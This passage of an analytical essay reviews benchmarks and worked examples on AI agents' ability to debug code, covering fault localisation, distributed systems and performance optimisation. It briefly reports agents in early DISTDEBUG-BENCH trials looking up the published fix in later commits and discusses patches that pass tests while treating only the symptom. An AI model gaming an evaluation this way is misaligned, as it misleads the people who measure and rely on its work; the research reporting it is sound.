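He then argues that the problem is unavoidable. If people could foresee everything a program would do, they wouldn't need to run it. Any program worth running must therefore do some things they can't foresee, and some of those things may be bugs. He allows for "pockets" of reducibility, in which some properties of a program are predictable even though its full behaviour isn't. For instance, he gives a short proof that one two-state machine adds 1 to every number.

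These pockets may cover most of what programmers care about. People have to run a sorting program to find out what order it will put a million names in, but there are short proofs that standard sorting methods always put names in order. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C programming language, is a strong counterexample to Wolfram's claim that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program doing anything computationally significant. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and Gu and colleagues note that CompCert comes with a formal, computer-checked proof that its translations are correct.

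Wolfram also accepts that many bugs in practice are ordinary human slips, such as off-by-one errors, and that current AI systems are good at finding these. His machines come from a search through all possible rules, whereas people write programs partly so that other people can follow them. His argument supports the part of premise 1 about exploration, since it gives a reason why reading the code alone will sometimes fail. The argument is weaker when the debugger, human or machine, can run the program and already has a failing case.

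### Reading more code than a model can hold

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and large programs don't fit in it. Gu and colleagues mention that Google has collections of code with more than a billion lines. A model therefore has to work from part of the code, and something has to select that part.

One approach is retrieval, in which a separate program picks out the files that seem most relevant to the bug report. A common method, BM25, ranks files by the words they share with the report and gives rare words more weight. Gu and colleagues describe how it failed on a bug in Chart.js, a library for drawing charts. Its top three files dealt with scales and general drawing functions, but the fix belonged in two files that dealt with bars. Armando Solar-Lezama, the paper's senior author, says in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) that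 standard retrieval easily misses the similarity between two pieces of code that do the same job in different words.

The other approach is to let an agent search for itself. It might look for a phrase from the error message, open the file that contains it, see which function produced the message, and search for whatever calls that function. This resembles slicing, except that the agent follows only the links that look promising. It can get through a huge program this way, but it may abandon the right path. *SHERLOC* (2026) gives a model four tools, which open files, search the code, list the folders, and show which files import which others. Repair agents that were given its findings processed an average of 36.7% less text while locating faults. The share of bugs they repaired rose by an average of about six percentage points, but that average includes only the best result in each setting.

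In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested agents that could search and open a project's files but couldn't run it. One task used 90 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs. For each bug, the agent saw the code of a failing test, but not the error message, and had five guesses at the faulty lines. Claude Opus 4.5 found every faulty region for 43.3% of the bugs, and at least one region for 65.6%. A template that made it state its premises and trace the program's path before answering raised these figures to 47.8% and 68.9%. The same template slightly lowered the scores of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

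These rates are far below the 98% or more that newer models achieved by reading Daxerer and colleagues' short programs. The tasks differ in several ways, but the errors suggest that the size and structure of the code matter. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to miss faults in code that the test didn't call directly. In one case, the test called a function for reading data files, but the bug was in a separate class that configured it. Faults that were spread over several files or required specialist knowledge, such as numerical methods for matrices, were also harder to find. The true rate of finding faults by reading may be lower still. On one bug, an agent without the template gave the right location after seeing only the test. Defects4J has been public since 2014, so the agent may have remembered the answer.

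In another of Ugare and Chandra's tasks, a model had to judge whether two proposed fixes for Django, a Python framework for websites, were equivalent. Both were supposed to print years before 1000 with two digits. One of them called a function named "format". The model assumed that this was Python's standard function of that name and concluded that the fixes were equivalent. But the file had its own "format" function, which expected a date and crashed when given a number. With the template, the agent searched for the definition and found the difference. Across 170 pairs of fixes, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent took nearly three times as many steps. A conventional analyser would have resolved the name correctly the first time, since such tools do this routinely. Some of the weakness is therefore easy to repair by giving the agent a better tool.

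### What Gu and colleagues found missing

In March 2025, Gu and colleagues listed three gaps that bear on code analysis, one of which was the use of tools. A system has to know which tool might help, when to use it, how to direct it at the right part of the program, and how to interpret the output. They wrote that most AI coding systems didn't invoke tools at all. That is out of date, because agents now routinely run commands, although the previous section's experiments with debuggers suggest that they don't always choose well.

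Another gap was finding the relevant code, and the Chart.js failure is one of their examples. They also cite a model that had the right surrounding code but still made a mistake when completing a test for a function that converts names from one style to another. It took the function's name from the name of the test, while the rest of the project used a shorter one.

The broadest gap Gu and colleagues describe is in understanding a codebase as a whole. To speed up a slow database query, for example, an engineer has to know where each part of the algorithm is, how it all works, which details make it slow, and what else a change might break. They suggest that models struggle with this partly because large projects contain custom algorithms that never appeared in the training data, and partly because training concentrates on writing code. In one experiment they cite, extra training on pairs of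 descriptions and programs made models better at writing code but no better at understanding it or predicting what it would do.

This gap is the most relevant to premise 2 because it concerns combining many pieces of knowledge about one program. But the paper is a survey of problems, and its examples come from models that are now old. It also attributes part of the gap to a lack of suitable training, as both sides of the 2023 exchange did.

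### A compiler with 53 million lines

*LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on LLVM, a collection of software for building compilers. The latest version of LLVM in the study has about 53 million lines in 160,000 files, while the largest project in SWE-bench has about 0.9 million lines. The benchmark contains 423 issues that LLVM's developers resolved between 2023 and 2025. About three quarters are bugs, and most of the rest are requests to make the compiler's output more efficient. Half of the issues took the developers six days or more from the report to an accepted fix, including time spent waiting.

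Tian and colleagues combined three agent programs with four models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1. On average, the agents resolved 6.21% of the issues. The best combination, SWE-agent with Grok Code Fast 1, resolved 10.87%. All four models date from 2025, and none was at the frontier when the study appeared in July 2026. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 are designed to be quick and cheap. Each agent had a limit of 50 steps and cost an average of 19 cents per issue. The results therefore show that a large, specialised codebase is hard for inexpensive agents, but they don't show how the strongest models would do.

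The study also tested the models without requiring them to find the right files. In this condition, they had no tools but received code from exactly the files that the developers had changed. The best result was 4.02%. Poor search can't explain this, because the models didn't have to search, but they also couldn't see the rest of the compiler or test their fixes.

Only 37% of the agents' patches could be inserted into LLVM's code, and only 22% produced a compiler that would build. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle with the structure and dependencies of the codebase. That is plausible for the patches that broke the build. But when a patch can't be inserted, the agent may only have made an editing mistake, which is easier to fix than a failure to understand a compiler.

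The 12 pairings of agent and model also succeeded on different issues. Together they resolved 36% of the issues in the benchmark, over three times as many as the best pairing alone. Tian and colleagues then built a system that collected all 12 patches for an issue, discarded those that didn't build, removed duplicates and had a model choose among the rest. It resolved up to 21.99% of the issues, twice the best individual result, without any improvement in the underlying models.

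## Reasoning from a failure to its cause

Tian and colleagues' models rarely resolved an issue even when they had exactly the right LLVM files. Anyone looking at the right code still has to work out how it caused the failure.

### From defect to failure

Suppose the library's program crashes while it is sending reminders. Two functions are involved.

```
def change_address(reader, new):
    reader.address = None
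    if is_valid(new):
        reader.address = new

def send_reminder(reader):
    post_letter(reader.address.street)
```

The defect is in the first function, which erases the old address before it checks the new one. If a reader mistypes her postcode, the program rejects the new address and leaves her with none. Her record is now corrupted, meaning it holds data the program should never contain. Nothing visible happens until the following week, when the second function looks for the street in an address that doesn't exist, and the program crashes.

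This chain from defect to corrupted state to failure can break at any link. If the new address is valid, the faulty function does no harm. If the reader never borrows another book, the program never sends her a reminder, so it never crashes. A defect can therefore sit in a program for years. When the program does crash, the error message points to the reminder function, which has no defect.

Following the chain forwards is fairly easy, but working backwards is harder because many different defects could leave a reader without an address. For example, last month's import of old records might have dropped some addresses. The programmer therefore proposes a cause, works out what else it would produce, and checks. If the address form is the cause, the affected readers should all have tried to change their addresses. If the import is the cause, they should all have joined before it. If half of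 them joined after the import and never used the form, both explanations are incomplete at best, and the programmer needs another.

A prediction helps us choose between two explanations only if it follows from one and not the other. Both of these explanations imply that the program will crash on the same readers next week, so seeing that happen wouldn't favor either.

### Repairs that hide the symptom

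The quickest way to stop the crash is to skip readers who have no address.

```
def send_reminder(reader):
    if reader.address is not None:
        post_letter(reader.address.street)
```

This is a symptom patch. The program no longer crashes, but it still erases addresses, and the affected readers get fined without a reminder. Fixing the root cause means deleting the line that erases the old address.

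```
def change_address(reader, new):
    if is_valid(new):
        reader.address = new
```

Someone still has to recover the addresses the program has already lost. Until then, the extra check in the reminder function may be a useful stopgap. It might even be the proper repair if the library lets people join without a postal address, but a reader can't tell from the code whether it does.

A test that only checks for the crash would accept either change. *ASAD* (Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati, 2026) gives some idea of how often a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. It describes a system that assembles a team of language-model agents to suit each bug. On Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, 277 of the system's patches passed all the tests, but only 223 were equivalent to the developers' own repairs. For FixAgent, an earlier system, the figures were 286 and 197. So about a fifth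 of the new system's passing patches and nearly a third of FixAgent's were not equivalent to the developers' repairs. Some of these presumably treated only the symptom and others were ordinary mistakes, but the figures don't separate them.

### Finding a fault by asking questions

In 1982, Ehud Shapiro showed that one part of this reasoning can be entirely mechanical. His method, algorithmic debugging, records every function call in a failed run, with its inputs and result, and arranges the calls in a tree. A person then tells the debugger whether particular results are right.

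Suppose a reader returns *Emma* at the library's machine at 3 p.m. on the due date, and *Dracula* at the desk three days late. The fine is 20p a day, so she owes 60p, but the program bills her 80p. Each call below is indented under the call that made it.

```
bill(reader) = 80p
    fine(Emma) = 20p
        days_late(due 1 March, returned 1 March 15:00) = 1
            round_up(0.625) = 1
        charge(1) = 20p
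    fine(Dracula) = 60p
        days_late(due 1 March, returned 4 March 00:00) = 3
            round_up(3) = 3
        charge(3) = 60p
    add(20p, 60p) = 80p
```

The bill is wrong, so the next step is to check the calls beneath it. The first question is whether 20p is the right fine for *Emma*. It isn't, because she returned the book on the due date. The second question, one level down, is whether the book was one day late, and it wasn't. The lateness function calls only the rounding function, so the third question is whether 0.625 rounds up to 1. It does, so the fault must be in the lateness function's own code. These three questions were enough to find the fault among ten calls.

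The search always ends at a call whose own code is at fault. If a call is wrong, either one of the calls beneath it is also wrong and the method moves down to that one, or they are all right and the fault is in the call's own code. The tree is finite, so the method can't keep moving down forever. It checks whether each result is right for the inputs the function received, so it doesn't treat the function that charged 20p for one day as faulty. With a better order of questions, it can often rule out about half of the remaining calls each time, as bisection does.

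The method, like Kuper's DEBUSSI, works most simply on programs without side effects. The address bug would cause trouble because the faulty function changed a stored record a week before the crash, so it doesn't appear in the tree for the failed run.

### Knowing what the program should do

Shapiro's method relies on the person answering the questions to judge what is correct. The question about rounding takes only arithmetic, but the other two require knowing the library's rules. If books were due back when the library opened on 1 March, all ten results would be correct, and the reader's complaint would be mistaken.

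Rules like this are often unwritten. Perhaps fines shouldn't build up on days when the library is closed, or a book left in the machine after closing time should count as returned the next morning. A programmer can ask the librarians, or notice what readers complain about. A language model trained on a lot of text about libraries could make a sensible guess, but that guess can be wrong for this particular library.

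Intermediate results can be even harder to judge. Any reader can check a bill, but few people know what a database's internal records should contain halfway through crash recovery, and those who do usually designed that part of the system. Much of the difficulty of debugging is therefore in knowing the program's purpose and design, and a faster search doesn't supply that knowledge.

### Diagnosing failures in distributed systems

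A distributed system runs on several computers that coordinate over a network, so the defect and the failure may be on different machines. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real incidents from 11 widely used distributed systems, written in five programming languages. For each incident, an agent receives the original report, any attached logs, and the code as it was before the fix. The agent has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure, but not repair them. Three annotators examined each incident and the developers' fix, and labelled 219 root-cause blocks in total, with a median length of four lines.

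The root cause spans more than one block in 46% of the 120 incidents and several files in 24%. In 75 incidents (63%), the system's own code provides no usable stack trace, which is the list of calls that led to a crash. The faulty function's name is missing from 82 reports. Only four incidents are performance bugs, so the benchmark mostly tests the broad version of the claim about debugging.

The table shows the averages for 13 models over three attempts at each incident, all using the same simple agent program.

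| Model | Faulty files found | Root-cause blocks found | Share of named blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 66.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.9% | 63.2% | 42.7% |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 62.0% | 40.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2% | 62.0% | 49.2% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 79.7% | 61.1% | 38.7% |
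| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.4% | 59.2% | 34.6% |
| Hunyuan3 | 74.1% | 54.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% runs from 65.7% to 79.3%, so its small lead over the next two models is weak evidence that it is better. Every model found the right file more often than the right block. Most also flagged a lot of code that had not caused the failure. GPT-6 Astra flagged an average of 3.3 blocks per diagnosis, compared with 1.8 in the labels, and fewer than half of the blocks it flagged were right.

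The content of the report made a larger difference than the choice among the leading models. GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks in the 16 incidents where the report named the faulty function but had no usable stack trace. It found 65.6% in another 42 incidents, where there was no trace and the report named neither the function nor its file or class. The older GPT-5.2-Codex dropped from 82.8% to 44.9% between the same two groups. The hardest group was seven incidents where the report again named none of the faulty code and the stack trace led to a different component. Of the 17 combinations of model and agent program that Jiang and colleagues tested, 12 found less than 40% of the blocks in this group. When a report names the faulty function, much of the reasoning is already done, so the 65.6% is probably a better guide than the overall score to how well the best model gets from a failure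 to its cause.

The agents behind these scores had little chance to test their ideas, while an engineer could try to reproduce the failure. Jiang and colleagues told the agents to prefer reading the code to running long tests, and set the models to medium effort where they could. On the other hand, the benchmark leaves out most bugs whose fixes changed more than 100 lines, along with any that the annotators thought impossible to diagnose from the report. Jiang and colleagues give no score for human engineers, so it is hard to tell how far 72.6% is from expert performance.

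A sound diagnosis can also score zero if it places the fault at a different point in the causal chain from the one the annotators chose. Jiang and colleagues checked for this in 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses that had identified none of the labelled blocks. Four explained the failure correctly but attributed it to a different piece of code, and the other 16 were wrong or incomplete. In a broader check, two AI reviewers agreed that about 4.5% of all missed blocks should have counted as found, which would raise the scores by only 2.3 points.

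Memory and copying are harder to rule out, because all the bugs and their fixes are public. In early trials, the copies of the code still contained later commits, and some agents looked up the fix. An automatic check flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts. After the researchers removed the later commits, it flagged four, which they discarded and reran. A model doesn't seem able to find most faulty functions from memory alone. On 66 reports that didn't name the faulty function or file, GPT-5.4 identified 21.1% of the faulty functions without seeing any code and 46.7% with access to the code.

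Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a correct diagnosis helps with the repair. On six bugs, an agent edited the right block in 9 of 18 attempts with a correct diagnosis, 2 of 18 with no diagnosis, and none with a wrong one. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier experiment in which developers who had a correct hypothesis early were far more likely to succeed.

### Repairing the bug, with and without evidence

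*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a working repair for each of 60 historical bugs from 13 distributed systems. A patch counts as working if it passes a hidden test. Every agent tries each bug twice, once with only the code and a description of the symptom, and once with a small bundle of evidence as well, such as log extracts, a stack trace or notes on suspicious code. The bundles are usually a few hundred words long and leave out the fix and any direct pointer to it.

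The bugs fall into three groups by how much of the system an engineer has to think about. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of bugs repaired from the symptom alone, and the second is the share repaired with the evidence.

| Group of bugs | Average of ten models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and timing across machines (31) | 31.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 64.5% | 41.9% → 67.7% |
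| Several processes (15) | 48.0% → 62.7% | 66.7% → 73.3% | 60.0% → 86.7% |
| One process (14) | 67.9% → 77.1% | 78.6% → 92.9% | 78.6% → 92.9% |

The evidence helped most when there was the most to search through. Out of 310 pairs of attempts in the hardest group, it turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. It also cut the average amount of text that the models processed by nearly half. But it helped much less with failures in the rules by which machines elect a leader or recover from a crash, where the repair rate rose only from 27.7% to 39.2%. Either the bundles for these bugs lacked the right evidence, or the models couldn't draw the right conclusion from it.

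Six of the ten models have published scores on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of Python issues. Those scores range from 73.8% to 80.8%, a spread of 7 points, while the same models are 42 points apart on the hardest group in DDBench. Yan and colleagues conclude that distributed debugging uses a kind of reasoning that the Python issues don't measure. But both benchmarks could measure a single ability at different levels of difficulty. With scores this high, most of the Python issues may have been too easy to separate the models. The same models also come first and last on both benchmarks, as one would expect if both measured the same ability.

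The two benchmarks can score answers wrongly in different ways. DISTDEBUG-BENCH may give no credit to a correct explanation that blames unlabelled code. DDBench accepts any patch that passes its test, which can include one that fixes only the symptom. Because it needs a test, DDBench also leaves out failures that nobody can reproduce reliably inside a single container, while DISTDEBUG-BENCH needs only a report and a known fix. GPT-5.4 found 66.6% of the root-cause blocks in DISTDEBUG-BENCH and repaired 33 of the 60 bugs in DDBench from the symptom alone, but the bugs and settings differ too much for a direct comparison. The models tested on DDBench are also older, and nobody has published results on it for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

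### Settling on the first explanation

Both studies include transcripts that show where the agents' reasoning went wrong. One example involves a bug in ZooKeeper, a service that keeps shared records for other programs. ZooKeeper runs on several servers that elect a leader and should all hold the same data. In the reported incident, server C was the leader and wrote a new record to its log on disk before servers A and B had received it. A and B restarted and carried on without the record. When C restarted later, it replayed its log and so had a record that A and B lacked.

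Developers had earlier changed ZooKeeper so that servers kept their data in memory during an election, which shortened the time that the service was unavailable. The new record was in the log on C's disk but not in C's memory. C therefore appeared to match A and B when the servers compared data, so the extra record stayed in its log. The defect was in the shutdown code, which kept the old data in memory. A later check might have caught the mismatch, but the shutdown code would still have produced it.

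The report is mostly about elections, so agents tended to search the folder of election code and build a plausible explanation from it. Jiang and colleagues call this "tunnel vision". Two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex began with nearly the same searches. One then read about how servers exchange data and blamed that. The other also searched for code that clears data or shuts a server down, and found the defect. The labels for this bug are open to some dispute, though, because Jiang and colleagues give the shutdown code as the root cause in one place and add a function from the election folder in another.

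Jiang and colleagues' statistics on tunnel vision are less convincing than the transcripts. They counted how often an agent's final answer lay outside the first two source files it had opened. This happened in 26 of 124 runs, and in only 9 of the 80 successful ones, which they take as a sign that agents rarely recover from a bad start. But an agent that opens the right file straight away has nothing to recover from, and this was the case in most of the successes. The 44 failures are more informative. In 27 of them the agent settled on one of the first two files, which fits tunnel vision, but in the other 17 it moved on and was still wrong. Most of the runs came from an agent program that the main comparison paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so newer models may behave differently.

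Majdoub and colleagues' system forces its coordinating agent to reconsider after a failed attempt by requiring a strategy different from those it has already tried. Using DeepSeek-V3, the system produced test-passing patches for 29.1% of the most complex Defects4J bugs, compared with 16.3% for a single-agent version. The full system also had specialist agents, reviewed their work and processed about three times as much text, so the gain can't be credited to changes of strategy alone. Always using the largest team of agents lowered the figure to 25.8%.

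### Stopping at the symptom

An agent may also trace a failure only part of the way back to its cause. Jiang and colleagues describe agents that found the code which raised an error and blamed it, without investigating what had put the system into that state. Yan and colleagues report a similar case in a library that helps servers agree on shared data. The program hung during shutdown because one thread (a task that runs alongside others) was waiting for another that had already stopped. Kimi K2.5 took 225 steps and wrote a workaround in the wrong file. When it also had a list of where each thread was stuck, it fixed the actual fault in 36 steps.

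In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right cause and then abandoned it. The database Kvrocks copies its data to a second server, and if that server reads slowly, the thread that sends the data gets stuck. The main server then keeps every change it hasn't sent, and its disk fills up. The bundle for this bug included an accurate test result showing that the stored data had grown past 512 megabytes, which is also Kvrocks' default limit on the size of its log. The model kept returning to this number. At step 128 it correctly worked out that the sending thread was stuck, but by step 158 it had attributed the bug to the settings. Its final patch only changed how much of the log the server keeps. Without the bundle, the same model changed the sending thread in 49 steps and passed.

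This looks like a failure to weigh evidence, since the agent had already read the faulty code and described the mechanism. It is only one case, though, and the patches that passed without the bundle were imperfect. They lacked the time limit that Kvrocks' developers had added and stayed under the test's threshold by only about 6%.

### Missing the evidence

Some agents never saw the evidence they needed to identify the cause. In another ZooKeeper incident, the decisive error was in a log file that came with the report. Agents opened the file early in both successful and unsuccessful attempts. In the successful ones, they searched it for the word "Exception". In the others, they looked at particular lines or searched for messages about elections, and so missed the error. Small choices like this can determine whether an attempt succeeds. Even GPT-6 Astra's score varied by more than 20 percentage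 points between attempts on 14 of the 120 incidents. Counting only its best attempt at each incident would raise its overall score from 72.6% to 76.5%, so inconsistency explains only a small part of what it missed.

In one of DDBench's bugs, ZooKeeper gave some records the wrong access permissions after a crash and recovery. Nine of the ten models failed to repair this from the symptom alone, although they read widely in the code that restores data. When the models also had the table of permissions as it stood after the recovery, all ten succeeded, including models that failed on most of the other bugs. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models had lacked information, not reasoning ability. But unlike the agent in Pinto's study, which was shut out of a live system, these agents could run commands in a container that held the code. They could probably have staged a crash and printed the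 table themselves, and knowing that the table was worth printing is part of the reasoning.

The bundles also bear on premise 2, which holds that exploration, reasoning and code analysis have to work together. DDBench in effect splits the work between one system that gathers the evidence and another that uses it. GLM 4.7, a fairly weak model, repaired 3 of the 31 hardest bugs by itself and 15 with the bundles, while Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 16 without them. This suggests that a chain of separate tools can match a stronger system that does everything, but the evidence is weak because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the bundles for bugs whose fixes were already public, and knowledge of the fix could have guided what it included. In a fairer test, one agent would gather the evidence without access to the fix and pass it to a different agent for the repair.

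## Slow programs, where all three abilities are needed at once

One agent can gather evidence for another only if it knows what to look for. A crash or a wrong result usually leaves something definite to collect, such as a stack trace or, in the ZooKeeper case, the table of wrong permissions. The narrow version of the claim is about slow programs, which may leave nothing definite to collect.

Suppose the library's website takes four seconds to show a reader her loans. Every line of code does what its author intended, and the list of loans is correct, so the programmer has no first wrong value to look for. She can only ask where the four seconds went, and she may find that they were spread over a hundred steps, each of which took a reasonable amount of time.

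What counts as too slow is also a matter of degree, and timings vary from run to run. If the page takes anywhere from 3.6 to 4.4 seconds, a single run can't show whether a change saved a tenth of a second.

The cause of a slowdown may also lie outside the code. The same program can slow down because a table has grown from a thousand rows to a million, a disk is failing, or twice as many people are using it. Hardware matters even when everything else stays the same. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) retested 740 changes that programmers had made to speed up real projects, timing each one three times on each of four types of Google server. Only 609 ran and beat the original code every time. Most of the others came from a collection in which the typical improvement was already close to zero.

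### What a profiler shows and misses

A sampling profiler interrupts a program at regular intervals, perhaps 100 times a second, and records which function is running and which functions called it. At that rate, twenty seconds gives 2,000 samples. If 1,200 of them land in one function, that function took about 60% of the time, give or take two percentage points. Programmers often draw the result as a flame graph, in which each function is a bar on top of its caller's bar, and the width of the bar is the function's share of the time.

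Another kind of profiler adds a timer to every function. This gives exact counts of calls, but the timers also take time to run. If a function runs for a tenth of a microsecond and its timer adds another tenth, the function will look twice as slow as it is. Small functions that run millions of times then seem more important than they are.

A profile shows where a program's time goes but not whether the work is necessary. Suppose the library's nightly program has to match 10,000 loans to 10,000 readers. For each loan, it goes down the list of readers until it finds the right card number, which takes about 5,000 comparisons per loan and 50 million in all. The profile will show nearly all the time in the function that compares two card numbers, although nothing is wrong with that function. The programmer could spend a day making it twice as fast, which would cut the job's running time by about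 half. Or she could sort the readers by card number and find each one by repeated halving, which takes at most 14 comparisons per loan, or 140,000 in all, plus a similar number for the sorting. To see that this is possible, she has to read the code that calls the function and understand what that code is for.

A profiler that takes samples only while the processor is working on the program also misses the time the program spends waiting. If the website spends 3.9 of its four seconds waiting for a database, the profile covers only the other 0.1 seconds. Rare events are easy to overlook too. If one request in a thousand takes two seconds and the rest take 20 milliseconds, the slow requests account for only 9% of the total time, even though they are the only ones users complain about.

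### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a partial repair can achieve. If a fraction *f* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes *S* times faster, where

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If a job lasts 100 seconds and spends 60 of them in one function, making that function ten times faster cuts those 60 seconds to 6. The other 40 seconds don't change, so the job now takes 46 seconds, a speedup of 100/46, or 2.17. Even if the function took no time, the job would still last 40 seconds, a speedup of only 2.5.

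The repair also moves the bottleneck. The code that the programmer hasn't touched now takes 40 of the 46 seconds, or 87%, so the old profile no longer shows where most of the time goes. The speedup so far is 2.17. If she takes a new profile and halves those 40 seconds, the job takes 26 seconds and the speedup is almost four.

### A queue near its limit

Amdahl's law adds up the time a single job takes. It doesn't cover jobs that hold each other up, as requests to a busy server do. In the simplest standard model, one server handles requests one at a time, and both the gaps between requests and the work each one needs vary at random. If the server can handle *μ* requests a second and *λ* arrive, the mean delay from a request's arrival to its completion is

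delay = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

Suppose the library's server can handle 100 requests a second and 90 arrive. The mean delay is 100 milliseconds. If a change lowers the server's capacity by 5%, to 95 requests a second, the mean delay doubles to 200 milliseconds.

The work per request has risen only from 10 milliseconds to about 10.5, so nearly all the extra delay is time spent waiting. The server could previously handle ten more requests a second than it received, and now it can handle only five more, so each burst of requests takes about twice as long to clear. The effect depends heavily on how busy the server is.

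| Requests per second | Delay at capacity 100 | Delay at capacity 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 ms | 13.3 ms |
| 50 | 20 ms | 22 ms |
| 80 | 50 ms | 67 ms |
| 90 | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| 94 | 167 ms | 1,000 ms |

The programmer has to explore first, but she can learn little from her own computer. With 20 test requests a second, the change adds less than a millisecond, which she would probably dismiss as noise. She needs measurements from the live server at its busiest, but taking them slows the server further. Detailed logging that takes 0.3 milliseconds per request raises the mean delay from 200 milliseconds to about 420. If the logging takes 0.6 milliseconds, the server can no longer keep up with 90 requests a second, and the queue grows until people give up.

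She also has to reason about what to measure. If the code hadn't changed and arrivals had risen from 90 to 95 a second, the delay would be the same 200 milliseconds, and the processor would be busy about 95% of the time in both cases. She can't use either figure to tell slower code from a busier library. To distinguish them, she measures the number of arrivals and the work per request. She finds 90 arrivals a second, as before, but 10.5 milliseconds of work per request instead of 10.

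Now she can search the code for whatever added half a millisecond to every request. Most of last week's changes affect pages that few people open, but one looks up the reader's postal address whenever any page loads. She times the lookup, and it takes half a millisecond.

This example supports premise 2, the claim that debugging needs the three abilities together. A profile alone would show the address lookup at 5% of the working time, well below older functions. A list of last week's changes would not show that half a millisecond mattered. But the example is also simple enough to turn into a procedure. A monitoring program could record arrivals and work per request every day, keep last week's profile, and report the new function as soon as the delay rose. Real systems are harder to monitor this way because they contain many queues that feed one another, and someone has to decide which ones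 to watch.

### What to record at Scalyr

Newman ran into this problem on a large scale at Scalyr, a company he founded in 2011, as Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* describes. Scalyr's product searched huge volumes of log data to help customers troubleshoot their web applications, and dozens of engineers worked on it over ten years. The system had to spread each search across thousands of servers, run it, and combine the results within a fraction of a second, while handling other searches at the same time. Code changes that looked minor could disrupt this process.

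A search split across 1,000 servers finishes only when the slowest server does. If each server is slow on one search in 2,000, independently of the others, 39% of searches will include at least one slow server. If a small change to the software raises that to one in 1,000, the figure rises to 63%. An engineer watching a single server would have trouble noticing the difference.

Newman's team couldn't record everything either. If each of 1,000 servers recorded 50 timings per search, 100 searches a second would produce five million records a second. The team had to record enough to follow the flow of work without creating more data than they could handle. Newman writes that this took "high-level judgement" about which few "hinge points" in the system mattered, and they collected data only there.

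A good hinge point is a place where the likely explanations predict different measurements. To choose one, an engineer has to know the code and have some idea of what might be wrong before there is any evidence. Newman also credits years of experience with that system. His account supports premise 2, but it is a short recollection that doesn't follow any one slowdown from start to finish. He also tells it to support a forecast that AI won't fully automate software engineering before the 2030s.

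### Tests of optimisation in real projects

Nobody seems to have tested AI systems on a problem like Scalyr's under controlled conditions. Researchers have built several benchmarks for the related task of making part of a real project run faster. They find a change that a programmer made to speed up the code, give an agent the project as it was before that change, and compare the agent's version with the programmer's.

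*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collected 102 such changes from ten projects. About 60% of the tasks involve code outside Python, often in faster and less forgiving languages such as C. An agent passes a task if its version still gives correct results and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's. When a task has several timing tests, *GSO* combines their speedups with the harmonic mean, so that one enormous speedup can't hide a slowdown. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the geometric mean is 10, which looks like a success, but the harmonic mean is 0.2.

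*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 498 changes from nine Python libraries for science and data. Each has a slow script written by hand. The agent also has to find the project's own correctness tests. The agent's score on a task is its speedup divided by the expert's, so a speedup of 1.2 when the expert's is 5 scores 0.24.

A third benchmark, SWE-Perf, has 140 tasks and times the projects' ordinary tests. Chen and colleagues found that the experts' changes to the code typically cut the running time by 0.03%, while repeated timings of the same change varied by about 1.4 percentage points. The expert change still met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement in all 12 repetitions on only 11 of the 140 tasks, compared with 39 of GSO's 102 and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498. An agent's score on SWE-Perf could therefore be largely noise.

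### From under 5% to 44%

In May 2025 no model passed more than 5% of GSO's tasks in a single attempt, and GPT-4o passed none. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to a winter update from GSO (2025). The maintainers noticed that newer models explored more at the start and considered alternatives before committing to an approach. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, a copy of the results from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with a high effort setting, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.2%. This list predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

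SWE-fficiency's official scores are much less encouraging. The best result in Ma and colleagues' paper is 0.225, for Claude Opus 4.5, a score they describe as less than 0.23 times the expert speedup. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists 0.348 for MiniMax M3, but MiniMax reported that score itself and nobody has verified it.

A few very low results can pull these scores down sharply, because Ma and colleagues apply the harmonic mean across tasks as well. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 99 tasks and scores 0.01 on one more. The harmonic mean is 100 / (99 + 100), or about 0.5, so a single failure halves the result. Chen and colleagues calculated that the ten worst tasks out of 498 carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a model's score. The scores therefore don't show that agents typically achieve a quarter of what experts do. In Ma and colleagues' own breakdown, GPT-5.2 beat the expert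 on 52% of the tasks, but its score was 0.148.

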